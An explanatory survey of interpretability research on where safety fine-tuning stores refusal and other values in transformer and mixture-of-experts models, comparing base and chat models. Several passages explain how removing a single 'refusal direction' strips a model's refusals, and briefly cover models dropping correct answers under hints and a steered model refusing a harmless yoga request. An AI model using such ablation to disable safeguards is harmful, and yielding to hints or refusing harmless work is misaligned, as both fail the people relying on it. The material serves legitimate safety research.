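# How Pretraining Architecture Shapes Where Fine-Tuned Values Are Stored in a Language Model

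## What does it mean to say where a value sits in a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text, and developers train it in stages. Pretraining, by far the largest stage, teaches the network to predict the next word across a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions or refuse them. Safety fine-tuning comes later and teaches the model to turn down harmful requests or, more broadly, to behave as its developer intends. It adjusts the network's weights, the trainable numbers that pretraining has already set. Researchers want to know which parts of the network carry the new behaviour, and how much this depends on the architecture, the arrangement of parts that developers choose before training starts.

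A "value" here means a stable tendency in a model's behaviour, such as honesty or unwillingness to help with violence. The term implies nothing about whether the model has an inner life. "Where" is harder to define because researchers use at least four tests of location, which can give different results.

### Inside a transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. Every layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write a layer's effect on a vector h in two steps, leaving out some rescaling:

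h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each part adds to the vector rather than replacing it. The running total is called the residual stream. Because the contributions are summed, a researcher can subtract one and see how the output changes.

Attention moves information between tokens through several heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head computes a query vector, a key vector and a "value" vector (unrelated to values in the ethical sense). The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much of the second token's value vector flows to the first.

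The MLP handles one token at a time. In most recent models it has three weight matrices, the up projection U, the gate projection G and the down projection D:

MLP(h) = D[σ(Gh) ⊙ Uh]

The up projection maps the vector to one with more entries. The gate projection produces a second vector of the same length, which passes through a nonlinear function σ and then multiplies the first vector entry by entry (⊙). The down projection maps the product back to the width of the residual stream. Each entry of the longer vector is a neuron.

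### Mixture-of-experts layers

In a dense model every token passes through the same MLP in a given layer. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model sets many MLPs side by side, the experts, and each token uses only a few of them. A small trained component, the router, does the picking. In the standard design that Li (2026) sets out in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, the router gives every expert a score sᵢ for the token x and keeps the k highest. The layer then computes

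y = Σ gᵢ(x)Eᵢ(x), with the sum running over the top-k experts.

Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(x) is its weight, exp(sᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(sⱼ) over the chosen experts. If four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1 and k is 2, the first two get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the other two do not run. The layer adds y to the residual stream, as a dense layer does with the output of its MLP. Some models also have shared experts, which process every token without routing.

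Tencent's Hy4, from November 2026, is an example of the current scale. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists it as having one dense layer followed by 77 MoE layers. For each token, each MoE layer uses 8 of its 256 routed experts and one shared expert. Only 49 billion of the model's 770 billion parameters (weights) are active at a time.

This sparsity affects learning as well as computation. Training adjusts each weight using gradients, which indicate how to change it to reduce the error, and Li notes that a token sends no gradient to the experts that the router passed over. Fine-tuning on refusals can therefore change only the experts that the router selects for the training examples, though fine-tuning can also shift which experts it selects. Architecture might in this way determine where refusal is stored, but whether refusal collects in particular experts is an empirical question.

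### From base model to fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training follows. The developer supplies pairs of answers, or a score derived from such pairs, and training makes the better answer more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known form of preference training.

Either kind of training can update every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper method that freezes each original matrix W and trains a small addition to it:

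W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the rank r is 8, then B has 8 columns, A has 8 rows, and together they hold about 0.4 percent as many numbers as W. The constant α sets the size of the update. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows that at rank 1, the update adds one fixed direction to the residual stream, with a strength that depends on the input. A change in the weights can therefore shift the activations, the vectors that the network computes as it runs, along a single line.

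### Four senses of location

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a dense 12-layer base model until it refuses harmful requests, and a researcher then asks where the refusal sits.

One way to locate a value is to subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights and look for the largest differences. In this model they are in layer 11, where training has mostly installed the wording of a polite apology. The weight difference shows where training changed the model, but it doesn't separate the changes that matter from incidental ones. The changes may also be sparse. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning altered only 5 to 30 percent of parameters, and that training those parameters alone reproduced the full model's performance.

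The researcher might instead train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the activations at one layer. In the invented model, layer 4 is the first layer where a probe perfectly separates harmful from harmless requests. A probe would do the same in the base model, since predicting text about poisons already requires some representation of the topic. A probe shows that information is present, but Barez and colleagues warn that later layers may never use it. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), probes on two models that handle both images and text were almost perfectly accurate at every layer, but intervening along a single direction produced an effect of 33 percentage points in Chameleon-7B and no reliable effect in BAGEL. Conversely, in the object-counting image models of *Causality ≠ Decodability,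 and Vice Versa* (2025), some middle-layer activations influenced the answer although probes could barely recover the count from them.

In ablation, the researcher silences a component, or removes one direction from the activations, and checks whether the model still refuses. In restoration, the researcher corrupts the input, copies in one activation from the uncorrupted run, and checks whether the behaviour returns. The invented model's refusals fail most completely without layer 6, where an attention head that fine-tuning hardly changed carries the harm signal from the words of the request to the final token, where the answer begins. A null result from ablation is weaker evidence than a positive one, because a second pathway may compensate for the missing part.

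In *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) combined probing with ablation. They ranked attention heads by how well probes could recover a given quality of an answer from them, then suppressed the top 15 percent. In Llama-3.1-8B, the honesty score fell from 0.61 to 0.14, compared with 0.41 when they suppressed the same number of random heads. Probes could recover verbosity from many heads, yet suppressing the best of them slightly raised the verbosity score.

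The remaining test is to transplant the fine-tuned weights of one part into the base model and see whether the behaviour comes with them. In the invented model, transplanting layer 9 is enough, because that layer turns the harm signal into a refusal. Ablation ranked layer 9 below layer 6 because deleting it from the fine-tuned model removes only some of the refusals, as layer 11 partly compensates. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) ran such transplants on four real models that they had fine-tuned on made-up facts about films. Using fine-tuned weights at just two places in the sentence, the first actor's name and the last token, nearly restored the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Using them everywhere else restored almost none of it. They transplanted weights rather than activations because a copied activation overwrites whatever earlier layers had put there, which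 makes it hard to tell a part that computes something from a part that passes it along.

So the invented refusal sits in layer 11, 4, 6 or 9, depending on the test, and all four results are correct. The probe and the ablation found something built in pretraining, while the weight difference and the transplant found something built in fine-tuning. The four tests address different questions, and a study that reports only one result answers only one of them.

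Finding where a behaviour sits in a model does not always show where to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on facts stored in the model GPT-J. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7 percent of the variation in how well an edit worked, and adding the restoration results explained only another 0.1 percentage points. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) later found that the match between the layers restoration picked out and the best layers to edit varied by model, with a correlation of 0.98 in one and 0.33 in another.

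Wang and Veitch took this point further in a study of truthfulness. They searched for the best possible edit at 16 attention heads selected by probes, and it worked about as well as fine-tuning all the heads. But the best edit at 16 random heads often worked just as well. Editing a single head was sometimes enough. Of 24 heads they drew at random, 5 sufficed, and none of those 5 had high probe accuracy. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour was located at the edited heads beforehand. This objection applies less to transplants, which use the changes that training made, but a part that is sufficient may not be the only one.

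### Reuse and its rivals

The reuse hypothesis is that fine-tuning mostly redirects components that pretraining already specialized and builds few new ones. If this is right, the components that matter after fine-tuning should already do a related job in the base model.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest case. It studied a task in which the model reads which object is in which box, then names the contents of one box. In the base model Llama-7B, 72 attention heads were enough to reproduce the full model's accuracy. The same heads recovered 97 percent of the accuracy of a version fine-tuned on conversations, and 88 and 89 percent in two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic. The arithmetic versions had larger circuits (sets of connected parts that together perform a task) of 175 heads, which roughly contained the original 72. *Neuroplasticity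 and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on another task similarly strengthened existing parts and added new ones that duplicated the old mechanism.

A rival view is that fine-tuning creates new mechanisms, so the parts that matter most after fine-tuning should have no comparable role in the base model. Its supporters can point out that some of the evidence that fine-tuning reuses existing mechanisms comes from tasks the base model had already mastered, where it had little new to learn. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) chose tasks on which fine-tuning brings a real improvement, and found that new circuits emerged, mainly through changed connections between parts.

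The other rival hypothesis is that the change is spread across the whole model. If so, ablating any single layer should have little effect, and only a large transplant should succeed. This could be true even if fine-tuning changes only a twentieth of the weights, because those weights can be scattered across every layer. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites an example from earlier work by Lee and colleagues, in which preference training against toxic language left the toxic components in place and added many small offsets that bypassed them.

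Different hypotheses may well hold for different behaviours in the same model. When Du and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after fine-tuning, the maps of where it stores facts correlated at 0.98 or higher, and the direction that separates true from false statements barely changed. However, the refusal direction differed between the two versions. This direction separates harmful from harmless requests, and changing it changes the model's refusals.

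### Architecture and data

Architecture matters to all of these hypotheses, but most directly to reuse, because a network's design limits what kinds of specialized parts pretraining can form. The five design choices at issue are whether the model is dense or MoE, how many experts it has, whether any experts are shared, how the blocks are laid out, and how many layers the model has.

Current models differ on nearly all of these choices. Solar Open has 48 layers, all MoE, with one shared expert in each, while GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 begin with dense layers for stability. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) compares five recent models and finds that they share only one component, the MLP's nonlinear function. These choices could plausibly affect where a value sits. Li observes that a few large experts tend to relearn the same common abilities, so removing one of them might do little. A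 shared expert is meant to hold what is useful for every token, and it processes every harmful request.

*Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026) varied such choices across more than 2,000 pretraining runs to find the best-performing configuration. The number and size of experts affected performance far more than shared experts or load balancing (the methods that keep all experts in use). However, a choice that barely affects performance could still affect where a behaviour is stored.

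Pretraining data also shapes specialization, and comparisons between released models usually mix its influence with that of architecture. Nief and colleagues found that fine-tuned weights at the last token alone recovered facts much better in Gemma and Llama 3 than in GPT2-XL and Pythia. These models differ in their training text as well as in their attention mechanisms and several other components, so the result cannot be attributed to architecture. A clean test would vary one factor and hold the other fixed. Barez and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by O'Brien and colleagues that varied the data, training three 6.9-billion-parameter models on differently filtered text. The filtering could remove knowledge used as a proxy for biological-weapons expertise, and fine-tuning cannot reuse knowledge that a model never learned in pretraining. The matching experiment for architecture would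 train different designs on identical text, give them identical safety fine-tuning, and then run the location tests.

### Why refusal stands in for values

Most studies of where values sit in a model look at refusal of harmful requests. Refusal is convenient to study because a researcher can assemble harmful and harmless prompts, and a program can judge whether the model complied. Studies report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers, or a harmlessness rate, the share that it answers safely. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) criticises this approach because benchmarks usually consist of a single exchange and reflect a "thin" conception of alignment, which puts compliance with a policy ahead of the context in which someone asks.

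Refusal leaves out honesty, moral judgment and weighing one person's interests against another's. It also leaves out values in the everyday sense, such as tradition or the wish for stimulation, which *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) traces to their own neurons. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) gives direct evidence that the omission matters. Removing the refusal direction from the model OLMo-3 cut its refusal rate on the test prompts from 25 percent to zero but changed its moral judgment score by only two percentage points.

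## Why would fine-tuning write onto parts that pretraining already specialized?

One reason to expect fine-tuning to reuse specialized parts follows, without needing an experiment, from how training computes weight updates. How far a weight moves depends on how the network already processes the example, which pretraining has largely determined.

### Why active parts change most

Take a single weight matrix W that turns an input vector a into an output z = Wa. Let L be the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, and let δ be the error signal, which gives the change in L per unit of change in each entry of z. The gradient for the matrix is then

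∂L/∂W = δaᵀ

and the weight in row i and column j gets δᵢaⱼ. If aⱼ is zero on some example, that example cannot change any weight that reads from entry j. The error signal also depends on pretraining, since it travels back from the output through all the later layers. Weights whose results the later layers ignore receive little of it. The parts that change most are therefore those that the training examples activate and that the rest of the network already uses.

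The same holds inside a dense model's MLP. A neuron whose gate is close to zero contributes almost nothing to the output and gets almost no gradient, so different text activates and trains different neurons, though the separation is less sharp than with a router.

A neuron that responds to every prompt also receives gradient from refusal training, but the contrast between harmful and harmless examples favours a specialized neuron. Suppose neuron A has activation 1 on all requests, while neuron B has activation 1 on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones. If the model refuses with probability p, the gradient on its refusal score is p − 1 for a request it should refuse and p for one it should answer. At p = 0.5, the gradient on neuron A's outgoing weight is −0.5 for a harmful request and +0.5 for a harmless one, so the two cancel. The gradients on neuron B's weight are −0.5 and 0, so training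 strengthens it.

But p starts near zero in a base model, so the gradient initially pushes both neurons towards refusal. The cancellation begins only once the model starts refusing harmless requests. If the training data contained only refusals, the gradient would not favor the neuron that detects harm. The argument for reuse therefore depends on the fine-tuning data as well as the pretrained network.

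### Two experts and one training step

In an MoE layer the router adds another factor. Suppose it has chosen two experts for a token and given them weights (gates) of 0.9 and 0.1. Look only at the last matrix in each expert, Dᵢ, and let the same activation vector a enter both, so that Eᵢ = Dᵢa. If δ is the error signal at the layer's output, the gradient for Dᵢ is gᵢδaᵀ. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η changes the expert's own output by −ηgᵢ|a|²δ. The gate then multiplies this change a second time on its way to the layer's output:

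effect of expert i = −ηgᵢ²|a|²δ

The effects of the two experts are 0.81 and 0.01, a ratio of 81 to 1, and an unselected expert does not change. A shared expert whose output the layer adds at full weight would have an effect of 1, slightly more than the larger of the two.

Developers usually train language models with Adam or a close variant rather than plain gradient descent. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large ones. In the example, Adam's first step changes both experts' matrices equally, so the gate enters the calculation only once and the ratio falls to about 9 to 1.

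| Ratio of expert 1 to expert 2 | Plain gradient step | First step of Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the weights | 9 to 1 | about 1 to 1 |
| Effect on the layer's output | 81 to 1 | about 9 to 1 |

Under Adam, someone who locates a behaviour by subtracting the old weights from the new would see two equally changed experts, even though one has nine times the effect of the other. An unselected expert has no gradient for Adam to rescale, but its weights can still change. Momentum can keep moving it if recent examples used it, and weight decay shrinks every expert's weights a little at each step.

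The router learns too. Write uᵢ = δ·Eᵢ for the rate at which the loss rises when expert i gets more weight. The gradient on the expert's score is

∂L/∂sᵢ = gᵢ(uᵢ − Σ gⱼuⱼ)

With two experts, this comes to g₁g₂(u₁ − u₂), or 0.09(u₁ − u₂), for the first expert and the negative of that for the second. Training raises the score of the expert whose output reduces the loss more. The factor g₁g₂ shrinks as the router becomes more confident. With gates of 0.99 and 0.01, it is about 0.01 instead of 0.09.

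If both experts start with the same output, the router gets no gradient on the first step. After a plain gradient step, expert 1's output has improved nine times as much as expert 2's, so the next step shifts routing further towards it, and a small head start can compound. Under Adam the two have improved equally and this push is absent at first. In either case an expert that missed the cut does not appear in the sum, so refusal examples cannot promote it directly. It comes in only if the token's vector or the other experts' scores shift, or if the developer adds a term to the loss that balances the load. (Some routers compute gates over all experts before choosing the top few, and in those the unselected scores do get a gradient.)

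### What the first controlled studies found

The earliest direct evidence comes from small artificial models whose skills the researchers chose. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on strings from a formal grammar, with tasks that included counting how often a given letter occurs. In one condition, 99.9 percent of the counting examples asked about the letter *a* and 0.1 percent about *b*. They then fine-tuned the model to count *b*, using strings that often or always held exactly one more *b* than *a*. A model could get the count right on such strings by counting *a*, as before, and adding one.

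The fine-tuned model seems to have done just that, since it performed well only on test strings where the pattern held. When fine-tuning used a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count a's and lowered its score on the new task. A linear probe could still read the number of a's from the fine-tuned model's activations. Jain and colleagues call such a small addition to an intact skill a wrapper, and they often found wrappers in the later half of the network. The experiment also shows that fine-tuning may reuse a part that is only correlated with what the developer wants. A model could similarly learn to refuse when it detects alarming words, without using anything that tracks harm.

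To see how much of the old skill was left, they retrained the fine-tuned models on it. When pretraining had included many examples about *b*, the models could count *a* again within 100 to 1,000 iterations. When such examples had been rare, recovery took about 3,000 iterations, a third fewer than the 4,500 needed by a comparison model that had learned to count *b* but not *a*. In their summary, they describe the skill as reviving after "only a few gradient steps", which understates how many were needed.

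In a second experiment, models learned to write short children's stories with plot twists during pretraining, then learned to leave the twists out during fine-tuning. Under one fine-tuning method, the share of stories with a twist fell to 12 percent, the same as in a control model whose pretraining text had no twists. Both models were then trained to write twists. After 30 iterations, the first model included them in 56 percent of its stories and the control in 31 percent, so part of the ability had survived fine-tuning and given the first model a head start. By 3,000 iterations the gap had closed, with the control slightly ahead.

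These results apply to fine-tuning with learning rates 10 or 100 times lower than in pretraining. At the higher of the two rates, the probes sometimes recovered less of the old skill. Small updates produce wrappers, and the gradient argument is also strongest when updates are small.

In 2024, Prakash and colleagues tested this question on a full-sized language model with their box-tracking task, which has seven boxes and a chance accuracy of 14 percent. Llama-7B scored 66 percent, and the two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic scored 82 percent, although the arithmetic data contained no boxes. In those two versions, the base model's 72 heads alone scored 72 and 73 percent, higher than the whole base model.

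The researchers then looked for the step that had improved. They ran a fine-tuned model and the base model on the same text and copied the outputs of selected heads from the fine-tuned model into the base model. Copying only the outputs of the heads that fetch the right object was enough to raise the base model to the fine-tuned model's accuracy. This held both for a version trained with LoRA and for one in which training could change every weight. The same heads therefore still fetched the object after fine-tuning and did so more accurately, but the heads themselves may not have changed, because an improvement in earlier layers would also appear in their outputs. The analysis also treated every MLP as part of the mechanism, so it could not have detected new computation in the MLPs.

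*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* fine-tuned three models of 1.4 to 6.7 billion parameters on five kinds of mathematical problem. Fine-tuning all the weights of the smallest, Pythia-1.4B, raised its accuracy from 18 to 79 percent on adding and subtracting numbers up to 300. At successive points in training, the study defined the circuit as the 5 percent of connections with the largest estimated effect on the answer.

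It found circuits in both the base and fine-tuned models. Before fine-tuning, the circuits reproduced at least 77 percent of the full model's performance, though that performance was poor. The nodes (attention heads and MLPs) mostly stayed the same during fine-tuning, while the edges, the connections between nodes, changed at two to three times the rate. Part of this difference comes from the method, since a node leaves a circuit only when it loses all its edges. New nodes appeared mainly in the middle and later layers, edges changed mainly in the middle layers, and the early layers changed little.

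Much of the disagreement with Prakash and colleagues is over whether a "part" means an attention head or MLP, or the route that information takes through them. Fine-tuning reused most of the existing heads and MLPs but created many new routes through them.

### Where longer training ends up

The gradient argument describes only the first step away from the pretrained weights. That step slightly changes the activations, the gates and the error signal, so the gradient has to be recomputed. With a small learning rate and a short run, the first gradient is still a fair guide to the total change. Experiments are needed to find where it stops being reliable, because the mathematics doesn't give a cutoff.

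*Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracked circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B through ten passes over the fine-tuning data. The circuits moved, considerably more in attention than in the MLPs. Fine-tuning replaced many of the critical components even on a gendered-pronoun task where the base model was already more than 85 percent accurate.

They then tested whether the circuit present before fine-tuning can guide the choice of which weights to train. In Mistral-7B, they trained only the 800 weight matrices that mattered most for arithmetic before fine-tuning, and this did no better than training 800 random matrices. Accuracy was much higher when they chose the matrices from the circuit of a model that had already been fine-tuned. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, giving more LoRA capacity to the five layers whose edges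 changed most raised accuracy on sums up to 300 to 82.7 percent, compared with 77.5 percent for five random layers, but finding those layers also required an already fine-tuned model.

This is the most direct evidence against using the pretrained layout to predict the final one, but it is not decisive. Training in the arithmetic test also had to preserve performance on a second task, and arithmetic accuracy never rose above its starting level, so the test is weak evidence about how a model acquires something new. A larger selection from the starting circuit did beat a random one. When Chen and colleagues compared ways of choosing components, those that used gradients did markedly better on their measure of how far circuits migrate. This fits the argument above that the gradient carries information about the coming change that a map of what components currently do lacks. *Beyond Static Interpretability*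 (2026) tries to predict such changes from the starting weights. In Mistral-7B, its predicted circuits were closer to those of the fully fine-tuned model than the circuits from methods that analyse only the current model.

In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models of up to 7 billion parameters on six datasets for sentiment, translation and question answering. The components that mattered for the answer were in a few layers, and these were mostly not the layers where attention patterns or activations had changed most. Activations changed most in roughly the last tenth of the network. This does not contradict the gradient argument, which is about weights. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the effects of early changes accumulate, and activations in the last layers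 can change a lot even if training barely changed those layers' weights.

Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in that the model often learns from its own answers. By the arithmetic above, text to which the model already assigns high probability produces a small error signal. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* reports results that fit this. Supervised fine-tuning usually changed 85 to 94 percent of the weights, as one would expect from an optimizer that evens out step sizes. When the supervised examples were the model's own selected answers, only about 9 percent changed. Preference training on unfamiliar data changed 92 or 93 percent.

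The few weights that reinforcement learning changes are spread evenly over nearly all layers and matrices rather than concentrated in one region. But they aren't a random selection, since two runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 60 percent of their changed weights, compared with the 37 percent expected by chance. When the seed, dataset and algorithm all differed, the overlap was still more than twice the chance level. Some weights counted as unchanged may have received small updates, because these models store numbers with only two or three significant digits, and rounding can erase an update smaller than about 0.2 percent of a weight.

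*The Path Not Taken* (2025) reports the same dependence on the starting model. For a given pretrained network, reinforcement learning tends to change much the same weights whatever the dataset or algorithm. But these overlap little with the principal weights, which carry the strongest directions in each matrix. Pretraining therefore strongly influences where reinforcement learning writes, but this does not show that reinforcement learning rewrites the parts pretraining developed most.

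Scattered changes in the weights can still act through a single mechanism that existed before fine-tuning. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied how models give up a correct answer after a hint such as "I think the answer is B", a behaviour closer to values than arithmetic is. In three of five models, resetting eight attention heads to their state without the hint reversed 69 to 92 percent of these switches, across four kinds of hint. Resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8 percent. Most base models already followed hints in plain text. Fine-tuning the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a hint, made it follow hints in chat format at least as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples.

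Restoring the base model's query and output weights for the heads that attend to the hint (a suggested answer) hardly changed a fine-tuned model's behaviour, so the difference between the two models lay elsewhere. The final reinforcement learning stage increased the effect of hints in 12 of 13 comparisons, and the researchers traced much of this increase to the six layers just below those heads. Swapping these layers' attention patterns between the models from before and after that stage moved the effect of hints 61 to 73 percent of the way from one model's level to the other's. Adjusting the attention of the hint-reading heads alone moved it much less. Here the heads date from pretraining, and later training changed the input they receive. This result covers multiple-choice questions, and the same heads play only a modest role when models answer in free text.

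None of these experiments trained a model to refuse, and safety training may work differently from other fine-tuning. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compared several fine-tuning objectives using a fixed dictionary of features learned from the model before fine-tuning. The overall geometry of the activations barely changed, but the set of active features changed substantially. Of the objectives compared, only safety training produced an asymmetry, and the study suggests that safety behavior may develop differently from, and earlier than, abilities such as reasoning or using tools.

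## Did the refusal direction exist before safety training?

Researchers can test reuse more directly with refusal than with arithmetic or box-tracking. In many chat models, a single direction in the activations strongly influences whether the model refuses, so researchers can look for the same direction in the base model. The first team to look concluded that it was already there. Later work extracted a direction from the base model itself and mostly found that it matched the chat model's direction poorly. Understanding what the method measures makes the two results easier to reconcile.

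### How researchers find the direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 13 chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. For layer l and token position i, they computed the difference between the two mean activations:

r(l, i) = mean of x(l, i) over harmful requests − mean of x(l, i) over harmless requests

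Here x(l, i) is the residual stream vector at layer l and token position i. The team used positions in the chat template, at the fixed tokens that follow the user's instruction and open the model's turn. Each combination of layer and position gives one candidate direction. The team kept the candidate that most influenced refusal on held-out requests while disturbing other behaviour little. Because this method selects a direction by its effect, it does not establish what the direction represents.

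Suppose activations had only two entries. Two harmful requests give (3, 1) and (1, 3), with mean (2, 2). Two harmless requests give (0, −3) and (−2, −1), with mean (−1, −2). The difference between the means is r = (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector is (0.6, 0.8). The harmful mean's component along this vector is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8, and the harmless mean's is −2.2.

Moving activations along the direction changes whether a model refuses. When Arditi and colleagues pushed Gemma 7B's activations towards the harmful side, it refused to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that the poses could be dangerous. Suppressing the direction in Llama-3 8B cut its refusal rate on harmful requests from 95 percent to 1 percent. The researchers acknowledge that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

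### What the base-model comparison shows

In an appendix, the same team took the refusal direction from each of four chat models and measured its cosine similarity with the activations of the corresponding base model. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Similarity was high on harmful requests and low on harmless ones, much as in the chat models. The team concluded that the direction exists before safety training, which "repurposed" it for refusal.

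The two-entry example shows why this doesn't follow. Let the first entry track how harmful the request is, and the second how strongly the model tends to refuse. A base model that represents harm but never refuses might have mean activations of (2, 0) on harmful requests and (−1, 0) on harmless ones. Their cosine similarities with the chat direction (3, 4) are 0.6 and −0.6, so the chat direction separates the two groups even though nothing in this base model connects harm to refusal. Arditi and colleagues did not intervene on the base models, so their comparison cannot show whether the chat model inherited a refusal mechanism or inherited only a representation of harm, which fine-tuning then linked to refusal.

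Real chat models do seem to represent harmfulness and refusal separately. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) examines cases where a model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. At the last token of the instruction, harmful requests that the model answered had activations close to those of other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, where the chat template ends, their activations were close to those of other answered requests. Harmless requests that the model refused were close to other harmless requests at the first position and to other refused requests at the second. The activations therefore track harmfulness at the end of the instruction and the decision to refuse at the end of the prompt.

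They also extracted a direction at each position and tested its effect. They appended a question to a harmless request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is good evidence that the directions differ, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not affect the model's judgment of harm, because steering towards refusal would favour the word "No" anyway.

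*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also reports that instruct models refuse far less when the template tokens after the instruction are missing. Some of the refusal mechanism therefore depends on tokens that a base model may never have seen. Arditi and colleagues, by contrast, read their base models' activations at a line break directly after the instruction, close to where Zhao and colleagues found the harm signal. *HARC* (2026) also treats harmfulness and refusal as separate directions, and fine-tunes models to couple them. None of this work shows when the harm signal formed, since Zhao and colleagues studied only instruct models.

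### Base models that refuse

Real base models sometimes refuse requests, unlike the one in the example. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions, and counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot". On average, the base models refused 48 percent of the requests and the chat versions refused 90 percent. Both groups refused about 3 percent of harmless requests.

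In two of the three models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the direction extracted from the chat model also worked in the base model. Adding it produced more refusals, including refusals of harmless requests, and suppressing it removed nearly all the refusals that the base model already made on its own. The suppression result matters more because adding a strong enough vector can force many outputs from a network. If removing a direction stops existing refusals, the base model was using something along that direction to produce them. This is the best evidence of reuse in these two models, and it fills the gap left by the appendix by Arditi and colleagues.

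One objection is that these networks were not strictly base models. Their developers trained them after ChatGPT's release, so the pretraining text may contain chatbot refusals. Commenters on the post added that Qwen2's pretraining data included instruction data and text generated by earlier Qwen models, which makes the same plausible for Qwen 1.5. They also said that Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data.

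The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on text collected before ChatGPT's release. It refused about half of the harmful requests, so leaked chatbot text cannot be the only source of refusal in base models. Its refusals were short and blunt, unlike the long, moralising ones from its chat version, Vicuna. Suppressing a single direction did not stop the base model's refusals. Steering with the base model's own direction often produced what Kissane and colleagues call "incompetent" refusals, replies that it doesn't understand or can't help. They suspect that fine-tuning changed the mechanism more in this model, though they note that LLaMA 1 is also generally less capable.

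Refusal rates in base models depend heavily on the prompt. In a check reported under the post, Pythia 12B, a model trained on a public collection of text, refused 13 percent of harmful requests. When the prompt first described a helpful and polite AI assistant, it refused all of them, often by saying it was unable to help. So pretraining may teach a model that assistants refuse some requests, without making refusal its usual response.

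### Transfer between training stages

Du and colleagues ran the reverse test, using refusal directions from earlier models to steer later ones. They extracted a separate direction from the base model, from a version with supervised fine-tuning only, and from the finished instruct model. They suppressed the direction for harmful requests and added it for harmless ones. The table gives the share of requests refused.

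| Steered model | Requests | No steering | Its own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | harmful | 98% | 1% | 95% |
| | harmless | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruct | harmful | 98% | 0% | 87% |
| | harmless | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B, chat | harmful | 85% | 4% | 13% |
| | harmless | 3% | 68% | 27% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised only | harmful | 99% | 79% | 99% |
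| | harmless | 1% | 100% | 85% |

In the Llama and Gemma instruct models, the base model's direction has little effect. Du and colleagues conclude that transfer from base to fine-tuned models is limited. They did not measure transfer from chat to base models, and cite Kissane and colleagues for it.

Their method can detect a direction that survives fine-tuning. They steered the Llama instruct model's true-or-false answers with the base model's truthfulness direction and with the instruct model's own. On a scale where 1 is a complete reversal, the two effects differed by at most 0.04 on all six datasets. The refusal direction's poor transfer is therefore unlikely to come from a general fault in this way of comparing models.

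Two rows of the table fit the conclusion less well. In Qwen, suppressing the base model's direction cut refusals from 85 to 13 percent, nearly as much as suppressing the chat model's own direction. In Llama, the base model's direction made the supervised model refuse 85 percent of harmless requests. Du and colleagues suggest that supervised training left this model prone to refusing and that later preference training corrected this. The direction from the supervised stage transferred fairly well to the instruct model, where suppressing it reduced refusals of harmful requests to 36 percent.

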